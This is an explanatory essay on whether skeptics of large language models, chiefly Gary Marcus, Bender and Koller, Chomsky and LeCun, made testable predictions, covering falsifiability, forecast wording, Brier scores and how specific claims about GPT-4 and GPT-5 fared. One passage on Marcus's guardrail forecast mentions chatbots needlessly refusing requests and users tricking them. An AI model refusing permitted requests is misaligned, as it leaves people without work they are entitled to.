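# Did skeptics of language models make predictions that could be proved wrong?

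## What makes a prediction about language models testable

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. Engineers make it by adjusting billions of numbers in a neural network until the network predicts well how existing passages of text continue. The program can then answer questions, translate, write software and hold a conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT made the technique familiar to the public at the end of 2022. Since about 2020, researchers and writers have disagreed about how capable these models can become. Skeptics hold that language models, even larger ones, will not yield general intelligence, though they may still think the models useful or dangerous. Proponents hold that larger or further-trained models will overcome most of today's failures.

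Skeptics and proponents disagree about how general language models are, meaning how well they can handle tasks unlike those in their training, across many fields. Looking at a model's answers rarely settles the dispute. When a model solves an exam problem, proponents take the answer as a sign of reasoning, while skeptics suspect that the training text, which developers rarely publish, contained a similar problem. Predictions about future models are a better test. If the skeptics are right, future models should keep failing at some kinds of task, whereas the proponents' view implies that models should come to solve those tasks one after another. Someone who makes a prediction before the model exists cannot change it to fit the result, provided that the prediction was definite enough to be proved wrong.

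### Falsifiable and resolvable

A claim is falsifiable when some possible observation would contradict it. In *Science*, a lecture on telling science from pseudo-science, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) used Einstein's theory of gravitation as his model case. The theory implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, so the stars around the sun should appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's expedition looked for the shift in 1919, and photographs without it would have refuted the theory. Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler, who could explain any behaviour by feelings of inferiority, whether a man drowned a child or died trying to save one. Popper called vague prophecy "a typical soothsayer's trick" and held that a theory is better the more it rules out.

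"Language models do not really understand anything" is not testable until the speaker names an observation that would change their mind. "No language model will ever drive a car across a city" is testable, but two people could watch the same car finish the same trip and still disagree about whether the prediction had failed, for example if a safety driver touched the wheel once or a separate program steered for the language model.

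A resolvable prediction specifies in advance a date, a test, a threshold on that test, a judge whom both sides accept, and exactly what is being tested. Forecasting sites have long experience with questions that lack one of these. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, include a check named after the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the Clairvoyance Test. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" is unlikely to pass, because there is no agreed way to tell such a goal from one that humans supplied. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) among the terms that have too many meanings to use without a definition.

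Whether a prediction can be tested depends on who judges it as well as how it is worded. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would be selling cultured meat, with a price limit of $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear how the bet should resolve, because the terms didn't define "regularly" selling something or what counted as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to decide afterward what they meant. To avoid this problem, Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has the site's staff or an outside third party make the ruling, and it requires calendar dates in place of phrases like "in this century".

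Famous commentators have some reason to avoid making testable predictions. Tetlock (2015), in *A Short Course in Superforecasting, Class I; Part 2*, observed that high-status pundits become skilled at seeming to make risky predictions. They describe a vivid scenario but leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood, so nobody can check their accuracy afterwards.

### What one success or one failure refutes

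A loosely worded claim that language models can't do something is easier to refute than a loosely worded claim that they can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates the logic with swans and unicorns. A single black swan refutes "all swans are white", but failing to find unicorns in one place does not refute "unicorns exist", because there might be some elsewhere. Similarly, one success refutes "no language model can do X". But if "language models can do X" means that some model can with some prompt, a failure counts against it only for the models and prompts that someone tried.

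In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known skeptics, published a set of easy problems that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, got wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* reprints many of them. Told that two trophies were on a table and one more was added, GPT-2 gave the total as five. That is good evidence about how GPT-2 handled that wording, but weak evidence about any later model. The forum post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* concerns a later model solving problems that Marcus had published. One commenter replied that Marcus's point was about classes of problem, such as physical or social reasoning, and that a model can solve every published example in a class and still fail on others.

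An undated claim that no model can do something is riskier, and by Popper's standard better, than an undated claim that some model will, because the second can never be proved wrong. A deadline makes the second claim testable too. If a proponent says that some model will pass a given test by the end of 2027, and none has by then, the prediction was wrong.

A single success can refute the claim that a language model cannot do a task, but only if guessing or a remembered answer would not easily produce that success. A program that guesses blindly on a question with four options has a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.75²⁰) of answering correctly at least once in twenty tries. If the claim is that a model cannot do the task reliably, it is a claim about how often the model succeeds. No single result can then refute either side, and both need a fair sample of attempts.

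A failed prediction can also have several explanations. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, because the prompt was confusing, or because the grading software misread a correct answer. The Internet Encyclopedia's entry explains this with the Duhem-Quine thesis, which holds that a prediction always rests on several assumptions and that its failure does not show which one to drop. Popper allowed scientists to save a theory by changing one of the other assumptions if the change led to a new prediction that could itself fail. When Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where that planet must be and found Neptune in 1846. By the same rule, a proponent who blames the prompt should produce a prompt that works on fresh problems. A skeptic who attributes a success to memorized answers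 should predict that the model will fail on similar problems written too recently to have been in the training text.

### The model, the model that reasons, and the system

People use "language model" to mean at least three different things. A bare model answers a question directly, without other software. A reasoning-trained model also works without other software, but its developers have trained it further by rewarding correct final answers, and it has learned to write out long working before it answers. A system is a model with other software around it. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a system as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where the harness is the code that builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls outside tools and keeps track of where the task stands.

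The claim "Language models cannot do arithmetic" is roughly true, doubtful or false, depending on whether the speaker means a bare model, a reasoning-trained model or a system that can run code. Asked to multiply two eight-digit numbers, a bare model that must answer at once will often get some digits wrong. A reasoning-trained model can work through the long multiplication in writing, though it may make a mistake. A system that can run code gets the right product by writing and running a line of code.

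Whether a prediction covers a language model alone or any AI system affects which theories a result can refute, as well as whether the prediction was right. In *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, Marcus limited one claim about OpenAI's model to what it could do "by itself" and expected lasting progress to come from systems with explicit tools for reasoning and planning. A system that succeeds by running code therefore doesn't contradict his view, and may even support it, but it does refute a prediction that AI would not be able to do the task. Long reasoning is harder to classify because skeptics and their opponents disagree about whether training a model to reason is more of the same method or one of the missing ingredients. A forecast that specifies in advance which systems count avoids that dispute after the results are in.

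### Rewriting one forecast

Marcus's post from the end of 2022 also predicted that "Reasoning about physical, psychological and mathematical world will still be unreliable". He added that GPT-4 would solve many items from earlier benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) but would "still get tripped up, particularly in longer and more complex scenarios". For the claim about the physical world, the name GPT-4 gives a rough date, which many such claims lack, but nothing else in the forecast would settle a dispute over whether it came true. A model that got 60% of physical problems right would fit the forecast, and so would one that got 98% right and occasionally failed on a long one, so only near-perfect performance would clearly contradict it.

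A prediction that both sides accept cannot help anyone choose between them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Scott Alexander quotes Marcus's offer to bet that, with a day's unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and his co-author Ernest Davis would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find many. Such a prediction can also be repeated for each new model with little change, and Marcus reused the sentence almost word for word in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5*.

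Two camps could disagree about this invented version: "On December 31, 2027, no language model on public sale, working without tools, will have solved 90% of a set of 400 new problems about everyday physics."

| Element | Original wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The release of GPT-4 | December 31, 2027 |
| What takes the test | GPT-4, tools not mentioned | Any model on public sale, long reasoning allowed, no tools |
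| Tasks | The physical world | 400 unpublished problems on everyday physics |
| Pass mark | "Unreliable" | 90% solved, each answered correctly five times out of five |
| Judge | None | An evaluator whom both sides name beforehand |

Each row needs some further work to become a test. The problems might be short stories in which someone fills a mug, carries it across a room, turns it over above a sink and sets it on a shelf. The question is how much water is left in the mug. Since Marcus expected trouble with longer scenarios, the set should include stories of two, five and ten events. The evaluator writes the stories after the model's release and keeps them private. The evaluator also tries them on a group of adults and removes any problem that most of the group gets wrong, so that trick questions are not counted as tests of physical reasoning.

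Asking a model every problem five times makes "unreliable" measurable. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 98% of the time would get all five answers right on about 90% of the problems (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90) and would just pass, while a model that was right 90% of the time would do so on only 59%. Real errors cluster on particular problems, so these figures are only a guide for setting the pass mark. The choice of problems also affects the score. For a model whose true rate is 90%, the score on a set of 400 typically varies by 1.5 percentage points in either direction, so the terms must specify whether 89.5% counts as a miss. They must also name a fallback evaluator in case the first one closes. To compare a bare model with a system, a forecaster can make a separate forecast for each and run both on the same 400 problems.

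It would be unfair to judge Marcus's 2022 sentence by this version. He never chose the 90% threshold, and a critic who chose it today would already know which models reach it.

### When a bad test misleads

Making a vague claim testable can change what it is about. Marcus wrote about the physical world, but the testable version of his claim covers only short stories about mugs. If a model passes, newspapers may report that AI understands physics, although none of the 400 problems involves catching a ball or steering a robot. A score on a poor test can therefore make the question look settled, when readers of the vague claim could see that it was still open.

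In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 expert reviewers to assess 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is supposed to measure. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured its target, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. One of their examples is a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how well the model handles large numbers.

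High scores also do not always carry over to new tasks. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested models on tasks in constructed languages and found that models with strong results on established reasoning benchmarks had difficulty with them. The new tasks might simply measure some other ability, but the researchers thought it more plausible that at least some of the established benchmarks do not measure the abilities they are named for. Still, the paper does not side with the skeptics on everything, as its title shows.

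Tetlock (2015), in *A Short Course in Superforecasting, Class II*, describes the same tension in geopolitical forecasting. Rigorous questions tend to be small, and the large questions people care about cannot go into a forecasting tournament as they stand. Critics compare the result to the drunk who searches for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. Tetlock's remedy is to ask several small, resolvable questions that each bear a little on the large one. To learn whether China is becoming more aggressive, one would ask about clashes around contested islands, fishing rights, drone sales and defence spending. When a participant objected that these events might not add up to an answer, Tetlock agreed, and claimed only that they tip the scales.

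How far a test result should shift the odds between two views can be worked out beforehand. Suppose that a skeptic, based on her theory, gives a model a 20% chance of passing the mug test, and a proponent gives it 80%. A pass is four times as likely on the proponent's view, so it should multiply the odds in favour of that view by four. Passing three more tests, on spatial reasoning, planning and cause and effect, would shift the odds further, but by less than four times each, because the same strengths may help the model pass several of them. Several such tests are a safer guide than any single benchmark of "generality", and they also address most of the worry about validity. A skeptic who thinks the mug test is irrelevant can say so beforehand by also giving a pass an 80% chance, and then neither a pass nor a failure shifts the odds.

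### The Brier score

Once forecasts carry probabilities, a scorekeeper needs a rule for marking them. The usual one comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a short paper by a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau who wanted to grade forecasts of rain. For a yes-or-no question the score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.)

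A skeptic who assigns a probability of 0.8 to the rewritten forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if no model reaches the mark by the deadline, and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if one does. Someone who assigns 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

Brier chose the formula so that forecasters could not expect to improve their scores by exaggerating. If a forecaster believes that the chance is q but announces p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and so best, when p equals q. If she believes the chance is 0.8, she should expect a score of 0.16 if she announces 0.8 and 0.20 if she announces 1. Brier wrote that a forecaster who thinks he can beat the system with zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself". A forecaster can still get a low score by answering easy questions, so her whole record needs to be compared with a baseline, the forecasts that an informed person with no special insight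 would have made.

Most claims in the dispute over language models don't include a probability. Marcus, for example, wrote "will". The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), therefore depends on how the scorer reads that word. If "will" means certainty, the prediction scores 1 if wrong and 0 if right. If it means a probability of 0.9, the prediction scores 0.81 if wrong and 0.01 if right. Anyone scoring these predictions has to choose a reading and state it.

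## Claims without dates about what language models cannot do

Many of the best-known skeptical claims have no date, so nobody can give them a Brier score. They still differ in what evidence would count against them. Some concern whether a model understands what it writes, and no answer from the model could refute them. Others describe how the models work in ways that can be tested, even if the writer never ran a test. The boldest are claims that no language model will ever do some particular thing, which a single genuine success would refute. One essay often contains several of these kinds of claim.

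### The octopus and the meaning of words

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". They use "form" to mean the observable side of language, such as sounds or marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers can intend by them. Text contains the expressions but not the intentions, so they concluded that a program cannot learn from text alone how to connect the two.

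They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion, vague praise is enough, because A reads sense into any friendly reply. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus cannot help, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

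The thesis about form and meaning rests on a definition, as the words "a priori" indicate. If the octopus had sent excellent advice, Bender and Koller could still have replied that A supplied the meaning. Philosophers of language still dispute the thesis, but even if it is right, it gives no reason to expect a model to get any particular question wrong.

The story does give such a reason, and Bender and Koller tested it. They sent GPT-2 a version of the bear message and got nothing useful back. They also had it complete "three plus five equals", and argued that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and any other pure language model. The claim about all pure language models was false before they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) had introduced GPT-3, which got every two-digit addition problem in the paper's test right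 after seeing some examples. Today's chatbots also give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller can accept all of this and keep their thesis, but not their practical conclusion that a program trained on text will break down once a conversation leaves familiar ground.

Research on colour words left a similar disagreement unresolved. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, found that models trained only on text represent colour words in an arrangement that partly matches human colour perception. A critic of the octopus argument can count this as a little meaning learned from form. A defender can reply that relations among words still do not connect the word "red" to anything red.

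The thesis also covers fewer systems than it did in 2020. It concerns programs trained only on form, and Bender and Koller allowed that a program given something more, such as computer code along with the results of running it, might learn some meaning. Developers now train the leading chatbots on images, people's ratings of their answers and rewards for code that works. Anyone who applies the octopus argument to a chatbot of 2026 also needs to argue that none of this extra training supplies meaning.

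### Chomsky and impossible languages

The linguist Noam Chomsky, with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull (2023), argued in the New York Times essay *The False Promise of ChatGPT* that machine learning can describe and predict but cannot explain. For example, saying that a dropped apple fell is a description, and saying beforehand that it will fall is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall because of gravity. A chatbot can write that explanation, so the objection must be that it does not understand what it has written. No behaviour could refute that objection, and the same is true of Bender and Koller's thesis.

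The essay also contains a claim that researchers could test. Chomsky has long held that people are born with a universal grammar that restricts the kinds of language they can learn. He and his co-authors wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs have no such restriction and learn humanly possible and impossible languages with equal ease. An impossible language has rules unlike those of any human language, such as a rule that places a verb's ending exactly four words after the verb.

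In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch, some on English and others on impossible versions of it, ranging from the four-word rule to randomly shuffled words. The models learned the impossible versions less well than English, which counts against "equal ease". Bowers and Mitchell (2025) replied in *Studies with Impossible Languages Falsify LMs as Models of Human Language* that models learn many impossible languages as well as real ones, and do worse on others only because those are more complex or more random. The original wording was therefore too strong, but a narrower version, about languages of equal complexity, is still in dispute.

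Chomsky and his co-authors also wrote that because language models cannot explain the rules of English syntax, they may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John will not talk to other people. The sentence means that there is no point in talking to John, and current chatbots read it correctly. Because the prediction says only "may well", this does not refute it outright. The claim that the programs cannot explain syntax has no such qualification. Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2025), in *Large Linguistic Models*, gave models the kind of exercises that linguistics students do, and found that OpenAI's reasoning-trained model o1 was far better than earlier models at drawing the tree diagrams that show a sentence's structure. The claim can be defended only if "explain" has the special sense that it has in the apple example.

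### LeCun's table

On the *Lex Fridman Podcast* in January 2022, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then chief AI scientist at Meta, made one of the clearest flat claims. He described putting an object on a table and pushing the table, which everybody knows will move the object too. He believed that no text explains this, so a machine trained on text, which he called GPT-5000, would never learn it, however powerful it became.

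GPT-4 easily answered such questions a year after LeCun's remark, so Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cited it as a failed prediction in *Situational Awareness* (2024). GPT-4's training data may have included discussions of LeCun's example, which became well known, but current chatbots also handle ordinary variants, such as a mug on a tray that someone carries away. The weak point in LeCun's argument was probably his premise. Few writers state that things on tables move with the table, but many sentences about trays, trucks and spilled coffee imply it, and a model can learn it from them.

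LeCun may have meant that a text-trained model would lack a working model of physics, whatever it wrote about tables. In the same conversation he said that machines had less common sense than a house cat, and that people give "way too much importance to language" as a basis for intelligence. The claim about physics concerns how the models work, and the evidence for it is better. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), which LeCun co-wrote, tested several systems on pairs of video clips, one physically possible and one impossible, such as a clip in which an object disappears while hidden behind a screen. V-JEPA, which was trained to predict missing parts of ordinary videos, usually made larger prediction errors on the impossible clip. Language models that accept video did little better than chance.

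The result supports LeCun's view that models can learn physics well from video. It is weaker evidence about the limits of text, because a model can fail to see what happens in a clip and still reason well about a written description of it. The language models in the comparison are also old by the standards of 2026. V-JEPA could only watch, and could not take account of an action when it predicted what would happen next. LeCun had said in 2022 that a machine probably needs to act to learn cause and effect.

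### What "hitting a wall" ruled out

Marcus made his best-known undated claim in the Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022). Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, the method behind language models. The title suggests that progress was about to stop, but Marcus wrote more cautiously that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He wrote that larger models had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He proposed hybrid AI, which would combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, the use of explicit rules and variables as in ordinary software.

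The title of Gary Marcus's 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" was wrong within a year if read as a forecast that progress would stop. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 95% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 92% on a set of school mathematics problems, while GPT-3.5 scored 86% and 57%. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from scale. Marcus also wrote that deep learning on its own "continues to struggle even in domains as orderly as arithmetic". In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad without outside tools.

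Marcus also wrote in the essay that deep-learning systems are very good at filling in between examples they have seen, but often do badly on anything new. François Chollet, an AI researcher, built the benchmark ARC around a similar idea. Marcus's own evidence was NetHack, a 1987 computer game that generates a new dungeon for each play. In a 2021 competition, a program made entirely of hand-written rules beat the best deep-learning entries by a score of 3 to 1. *BALROG* (Paglieri et al., 2024) later tested language models on the game, and the best of them made only about 1.5% of the possible progress, though that score is weak evidence about the models of 2026. A model that played NetHack well without hand-written rules would be strong evidence against Marcus's explanation of the 2021 result.

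Many of Marcus's remarks were about reliability. He wrote that deep learning is best when "rough-ready results" are enough, as in finding a rabbit among the photos on a phone, and that a single error in radiology or driving can kill someone. He also cited a Google paper to argue that larger models become more fluent without becoming more trustworthy. If by "wall" Marcus meant a limit on reliability, GPT-4's better scores did not refute him, because a model can improve on every benchmark and still be too erratic to drive a car. But he did not say how low the error rate would have to be to prove him wrong.

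### Whether the goalposts moved

Critics often accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts, meaning that when a model does what they said it could not do, they replace the claim with a harder one. We can test this accusation when an author has written about the same subject several times. Marcus was already writing about a wall in *Deep Learning*, a 2018 paper, where he traced the idea to something he had written in 2012. The table adds the 2022 essay, his December 2024 reply to a critic, and an early 2025 post looking back at the essay.

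| Date | Subject | Marcus's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Deep learning | "may well be approaching a wall" |
| March 2022 | Deep learning | "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns" |
| December 2024 | Language models | Returns diminishing "now or very soon" |
| Early 2025 | "Pure" language models | The essay had anticipated their "slowing" |

The slowdown was described as "approaching" in 2018 and again in 2022, and as coming "now or very soon" at the end of 2024. These statements were hedged, so none is false, but a forecaster who had given an 80% chance of a slowdown within two years each time would have received at least one bad Brier score.

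The subject of the claims also became narrower. In the early 2025 post, Marcus conceded that the essay had not anticipated how well Deep Research, an OpenAI system that searches the web and writes reports, would work. In 2022 he had written that GPT-3 could not integrate information from basic web searches. He called the essay "bang on" in most other respects, including the slowing of pure language models.

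For systems with tools, the 2022 text supports treating the word "pure" as a clarification. In it, Marcus argued against "pure deep learning" and recommended hybrids. His examples of successful hybrids included AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a conventional search through possible Go moves. By that standard, a language model that runs code or queries a search engine is also a hybrid.

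Reasoning-trained models that work without tools are harder to classify. They are products of deep learning under any ordinary definition, so the essay's title covers them. Marcus can reasonably answer that his sentence about diminishing returns comes from a passage on OpenAI's scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and concerned only this kind of growth. On that reading, "pure" accurately restates one paragraph of the essay but leaves out much of what the title covered. In the 2025 post, Marcus presented the slowing of pure models as something he had predicted in the essay, and did not mention that the wording had changed.

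Marcus made a similar change in an interview with Communications of the ACM, where he said the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. General intelligence is a side topic in the essay, which spends far more space on trust, comprehension and self-driving cars. The newer summary is harder to refute. A reader of his newsletter had objected to the essay's title on the grounds that GPT-4 was a significant advance and appeared about a year later. That objection fails if the essay was only about general intelligence.

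Marcus's fullest defence is *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, his reply to a December 2024 essay in which the technology journalist Casey Newton criticized AI skepticism. Marcus accused Newton of confusing improvement on one example with improvement on a general class of errors. In 2020, Marcus and Ernest Davis had written that GPT-3 had trouble with causality and with physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning. Newer models could solve their published examples, which by then were presumably in the training data, but Marcus held that none of these areas had been "remotely robustly solved".

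This defence is consistent with what Marcus and Davis wrote in 2020, since they had named classes of reasoning. Its weakness is that "robustly" doesn't specify how well a model must perform, just as "unreliable" didn't in Marcus's forecast about GPT-4. The suggestion about training data is more useful because anyone can test it on new problems.

Marcus also complained of being caricatured, and the record supports him on this point. Newton had associated him with the view that superintelligence might never arrive and that language models would soon go the way of NFTs, the digital collectibles whose market collapsed. Marcus answered that he always says artificial general intelligence "will come, just not soon", and that it will need hybrid systems with language models as one tool among many. In the 2022 essay, he had called for combining deep learning with symbols and wrote that he felt optimistic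 about AI for the first time in 40 years. But "just not soon", like his other claims, gives no date.

In his later interview with Fridman, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann Lecun*, LeCun's examples of what computers could not do were physical tasks, such as grabbing an object or learning to clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher. Claims about such tasks are much harder to refute than his earlier one about a pushed table, and a critic could say he had moved the goalposts. But LeCun had already compared machines with cats and teenage drivers in 2022, so the emphasis on physical skill was not new.

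LeCun's general claim became broader. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him as ruling out human-level intelligence from "just training on text". In a December 2025 podcast, *EP20* (2025), he also dismissed the methods that developers had since added, including synthetic data, further training by thousands of hired people, and new forms of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. "It's just never going to work," he said of reaching superintelligence that way. He did not exempt the newer methods, as someone retreating under pressure would have, but neither claim gives a date.

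Marcus has also accused LeCun of inconsistency. His *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?* recounts that LeCun was among those who mocked the "wall" title in 2022. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus wrote that his own view had not changed since 2019, while LeCun had begun to make the same criticisms of language models without acknowledging that he had ever disagreed. The two still disagree about the remedy. Marcus wants symbols built in, whereas LeCun told Fridman that he did not know how to make logic-based reasoning compatible with efficient learning.

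### Undated claims by proponents

Proponents have also made many claims without dates. Vox describes the slogan "scale is all you need" as the view that more training data and computing power will keep improving the models, so anyone with a complaint about a language model should wait for a bigger one. In November 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told MIT Technology Review that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything". In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, wrote on Twitter, "The Game is Over!" and said that what remained was a matter of scale. Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, wrote in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, either now or "in the near future". Ng's claim is the most specific of these because he described the tasks it covers, but he gave no date.

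Proponents' undated claims cannot be proved wrong on any particular day. If the largest model of 2026 cannot do something, a proponent can point to the model of 2027, and "scale is all you need" doesn't specify how large a model must be to test it. Skeptics who wrote "never" took a greater risk, because one success would refute them, and several have been proved wrong. A tally of refuted undated claims will therefore show mostly skeptics' mistakes, even if proponents were wrong just as often.

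## Year-end and next-model forecasts that skeptics graded themselves

Some skeptics have tied their predictions to a calendar year or to the next big model, which gives each prediction a deadline. Most of them graded the results themselves. In August 2025 Marcus wrote that he had been "right on the money" about GPT-4, and at the end of that year he counted sixteen of his seventeen most confident predictions for 2025 as correct. Most of the seventeen did come true as he worded them. But a forecaster can fill a list with things that nearly everyone expects, so it also matters whether each prediction could have failed and whether informed people disagreed with it at the time.

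### Seven predictions about GPT-4

On Christmas Day 2022, eleven weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, Marcus published seven "dark predictions" about it. He guaranteed that "minds will be blown", because everyone he knew who had tried the model was impressed. He expected the old problems to remain because GPT-4 was rumoured to have essentially the same architecture as GPT-3.

He predicted that GPT-4 would be "reckless and hard to control" and would make a significant number of stupid errors. GPT-4 did make such errors, but almost any imperfect system would. If a million people each ask one question, a model that is right 99.9% of the time still gives a thousand wrong answers. OpenAI itself warned in its GPT-4 technical report that the model was not fully reliable.

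His forecast about reasoning set no threshold for success. More boldly, he predicted that GPT-4 would either resist medical questions or occasionally give dangerous nonsense, and that nobody would be able to rely on its medical advice. Nori, King and colleagues (2023) soon reported in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* that the model beat the pass mark of the US medical licensing exam by more than 20 points. That result shows medical knowledge, but it doesn't show that the advice was safe, and a single dangerous answer would be enough to fulfil the prediction of "occasionally" giving dangerous nonsense.

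Marcus also expected hallucinations, invented facts stated with confidence, to be "common, and easily induced". That prediction would have been wrong if GPT-4 had almost stopped inventing things, but it held up. His prediction about guardrails, the rules that make a chatbot refuse some requests, was harder to prove wrong. He wrote that they would waver between too weak and too strong, so it would be confirmed whenever a user tricked the chatbot or the chatbot refused a request needlessly. In December 2022 he had also warned that AI would spread misinformation. Two years later he wrote that it had spread widely but had done less harm than he feared.

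His claims about general intelligence were the easiest to check, because each was about a task that an observer could have watched GPT-4 attempt. He predicted that GPT-4 "by itself" would not drive a car reliably or guide a robot as versatile as Rosie, the housekeeper in the cartoon *The Jetsons*. He also predicted that it would not beat Cicero, a Meta program that combines a language model with a separate planning program to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Few informed people in 2022 expected a text model to drive a car unaided, so he deserves little credit for being right.

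He predicted that aligning models with human values would remain an unsolved problem, and that people would find examples of concealed bias "within days or months". The second prediction has the shortest deadline on the list, but a single example would be enough to confirm it.

Marcus's last prediction was that within a decade, "maybe much less", the field would move from scaling up language models to combining them with other techniques, and that historians writing in 2043 would conclude there had been too much emphasis on language models. Many proponents disagreed in 2022, so he was taking a real risk. He can fairly claim some credit, since the leading chatbots now search the web and run code. A proponent can answer that the models learned to use those tools through more deep learning, and that developers kept scaling. At the start of 2025, Marcus listed this prediction as still pending.

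### Connecting GPT-4 to other programs

Marcus's remaining prediction was the riskiest because programmers could refute it by building working software. He wrote that nobody would be able to "simply and directly hook up" GPT-4's output to a database or virtual assistant "with predictable results". He predicted that people building assistants would be unable to match users' words to what users wanted reliably enough.

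A calendar program needs a date, a time and a name in fixed fields, but a language model writes sentences. If the model's output has the wrong form, the calendar program rejects it. If the form is right but the content is wrong, the program can book a meeting on the wrong day.

In June 2023 OpenAI gave programmers a way to describe their software's functions to GPT-4, so that it could reply with a function's name and the values to put into it. OpenAI (2024), in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, reported that the June 2023 model followed complicated formats less than 40% of the time in its tests. A newer model, after extra training, followed them 93% of the time, and the score rose to 100% when OpenAI added software that blocks any piece of text that would break the format. So Marcus was right about the form of GPT-4's output at release, but the problem had largely gone by August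 2024. The added software also fits his preference for hybrid systems.

Getting the content right was harder. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could turn plain-English questions about 95 databases into queries that returned the right answers. GPT-4 succeeded about 55% of the time and people about 93%. This is close to a direct test of Marcus's claim about databases, and the result supports him.

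Many companies built products on GPT-4 anyway. A customer-service assistant can be useful if it drafts replies that an employee reads before sending. Marcus's wording doesn't fit such cases well, because "reliably enough" depends on what the customer needs and who checks the result. His prediction is best judged right about GPT-4 connected "simply and directly", but wrong if it meant that such products would be useless.

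Marcus reused the prediction for GPT-5, and by then it was much harder to defend. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, himself skeptical of language models, described the change in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). When he first asked ChatGPT how to adapt a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular chip, it gave him calls to Apple functions that did not exist. He wrote that coding assistants had improved rapidly in 2025 and no longer caused that kind of trouble. Such an assistant turns a request into commands for other programs to run, then uses the error messages to correct itself. The GPT-5 version of the prediction therefore failed for software development, but it is less clear whether it failed elsewhere. At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote that agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, had not turned out to be reliable.

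### The same list for GPT-5

Marcus disclosed at the end of his GPT-5 post that he had taken virtually every word from his GPT-4 post, replaced the model's name and "trimmed a few lines". The cuts included the forecasts about medicine and a prediction that bad actors would eventually copy much of GPT-4. He added one word, "agents", to the list of those who would struggle to connect the model to other software.

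Marcus evidently reused the text to show that the problems persist, but doing so also extended one deadline. "Within a decade" meant by the end of 2032 when he first wrote it and by August 2035 when he posted it again. The date of the historians' verdict stayed at 2043.

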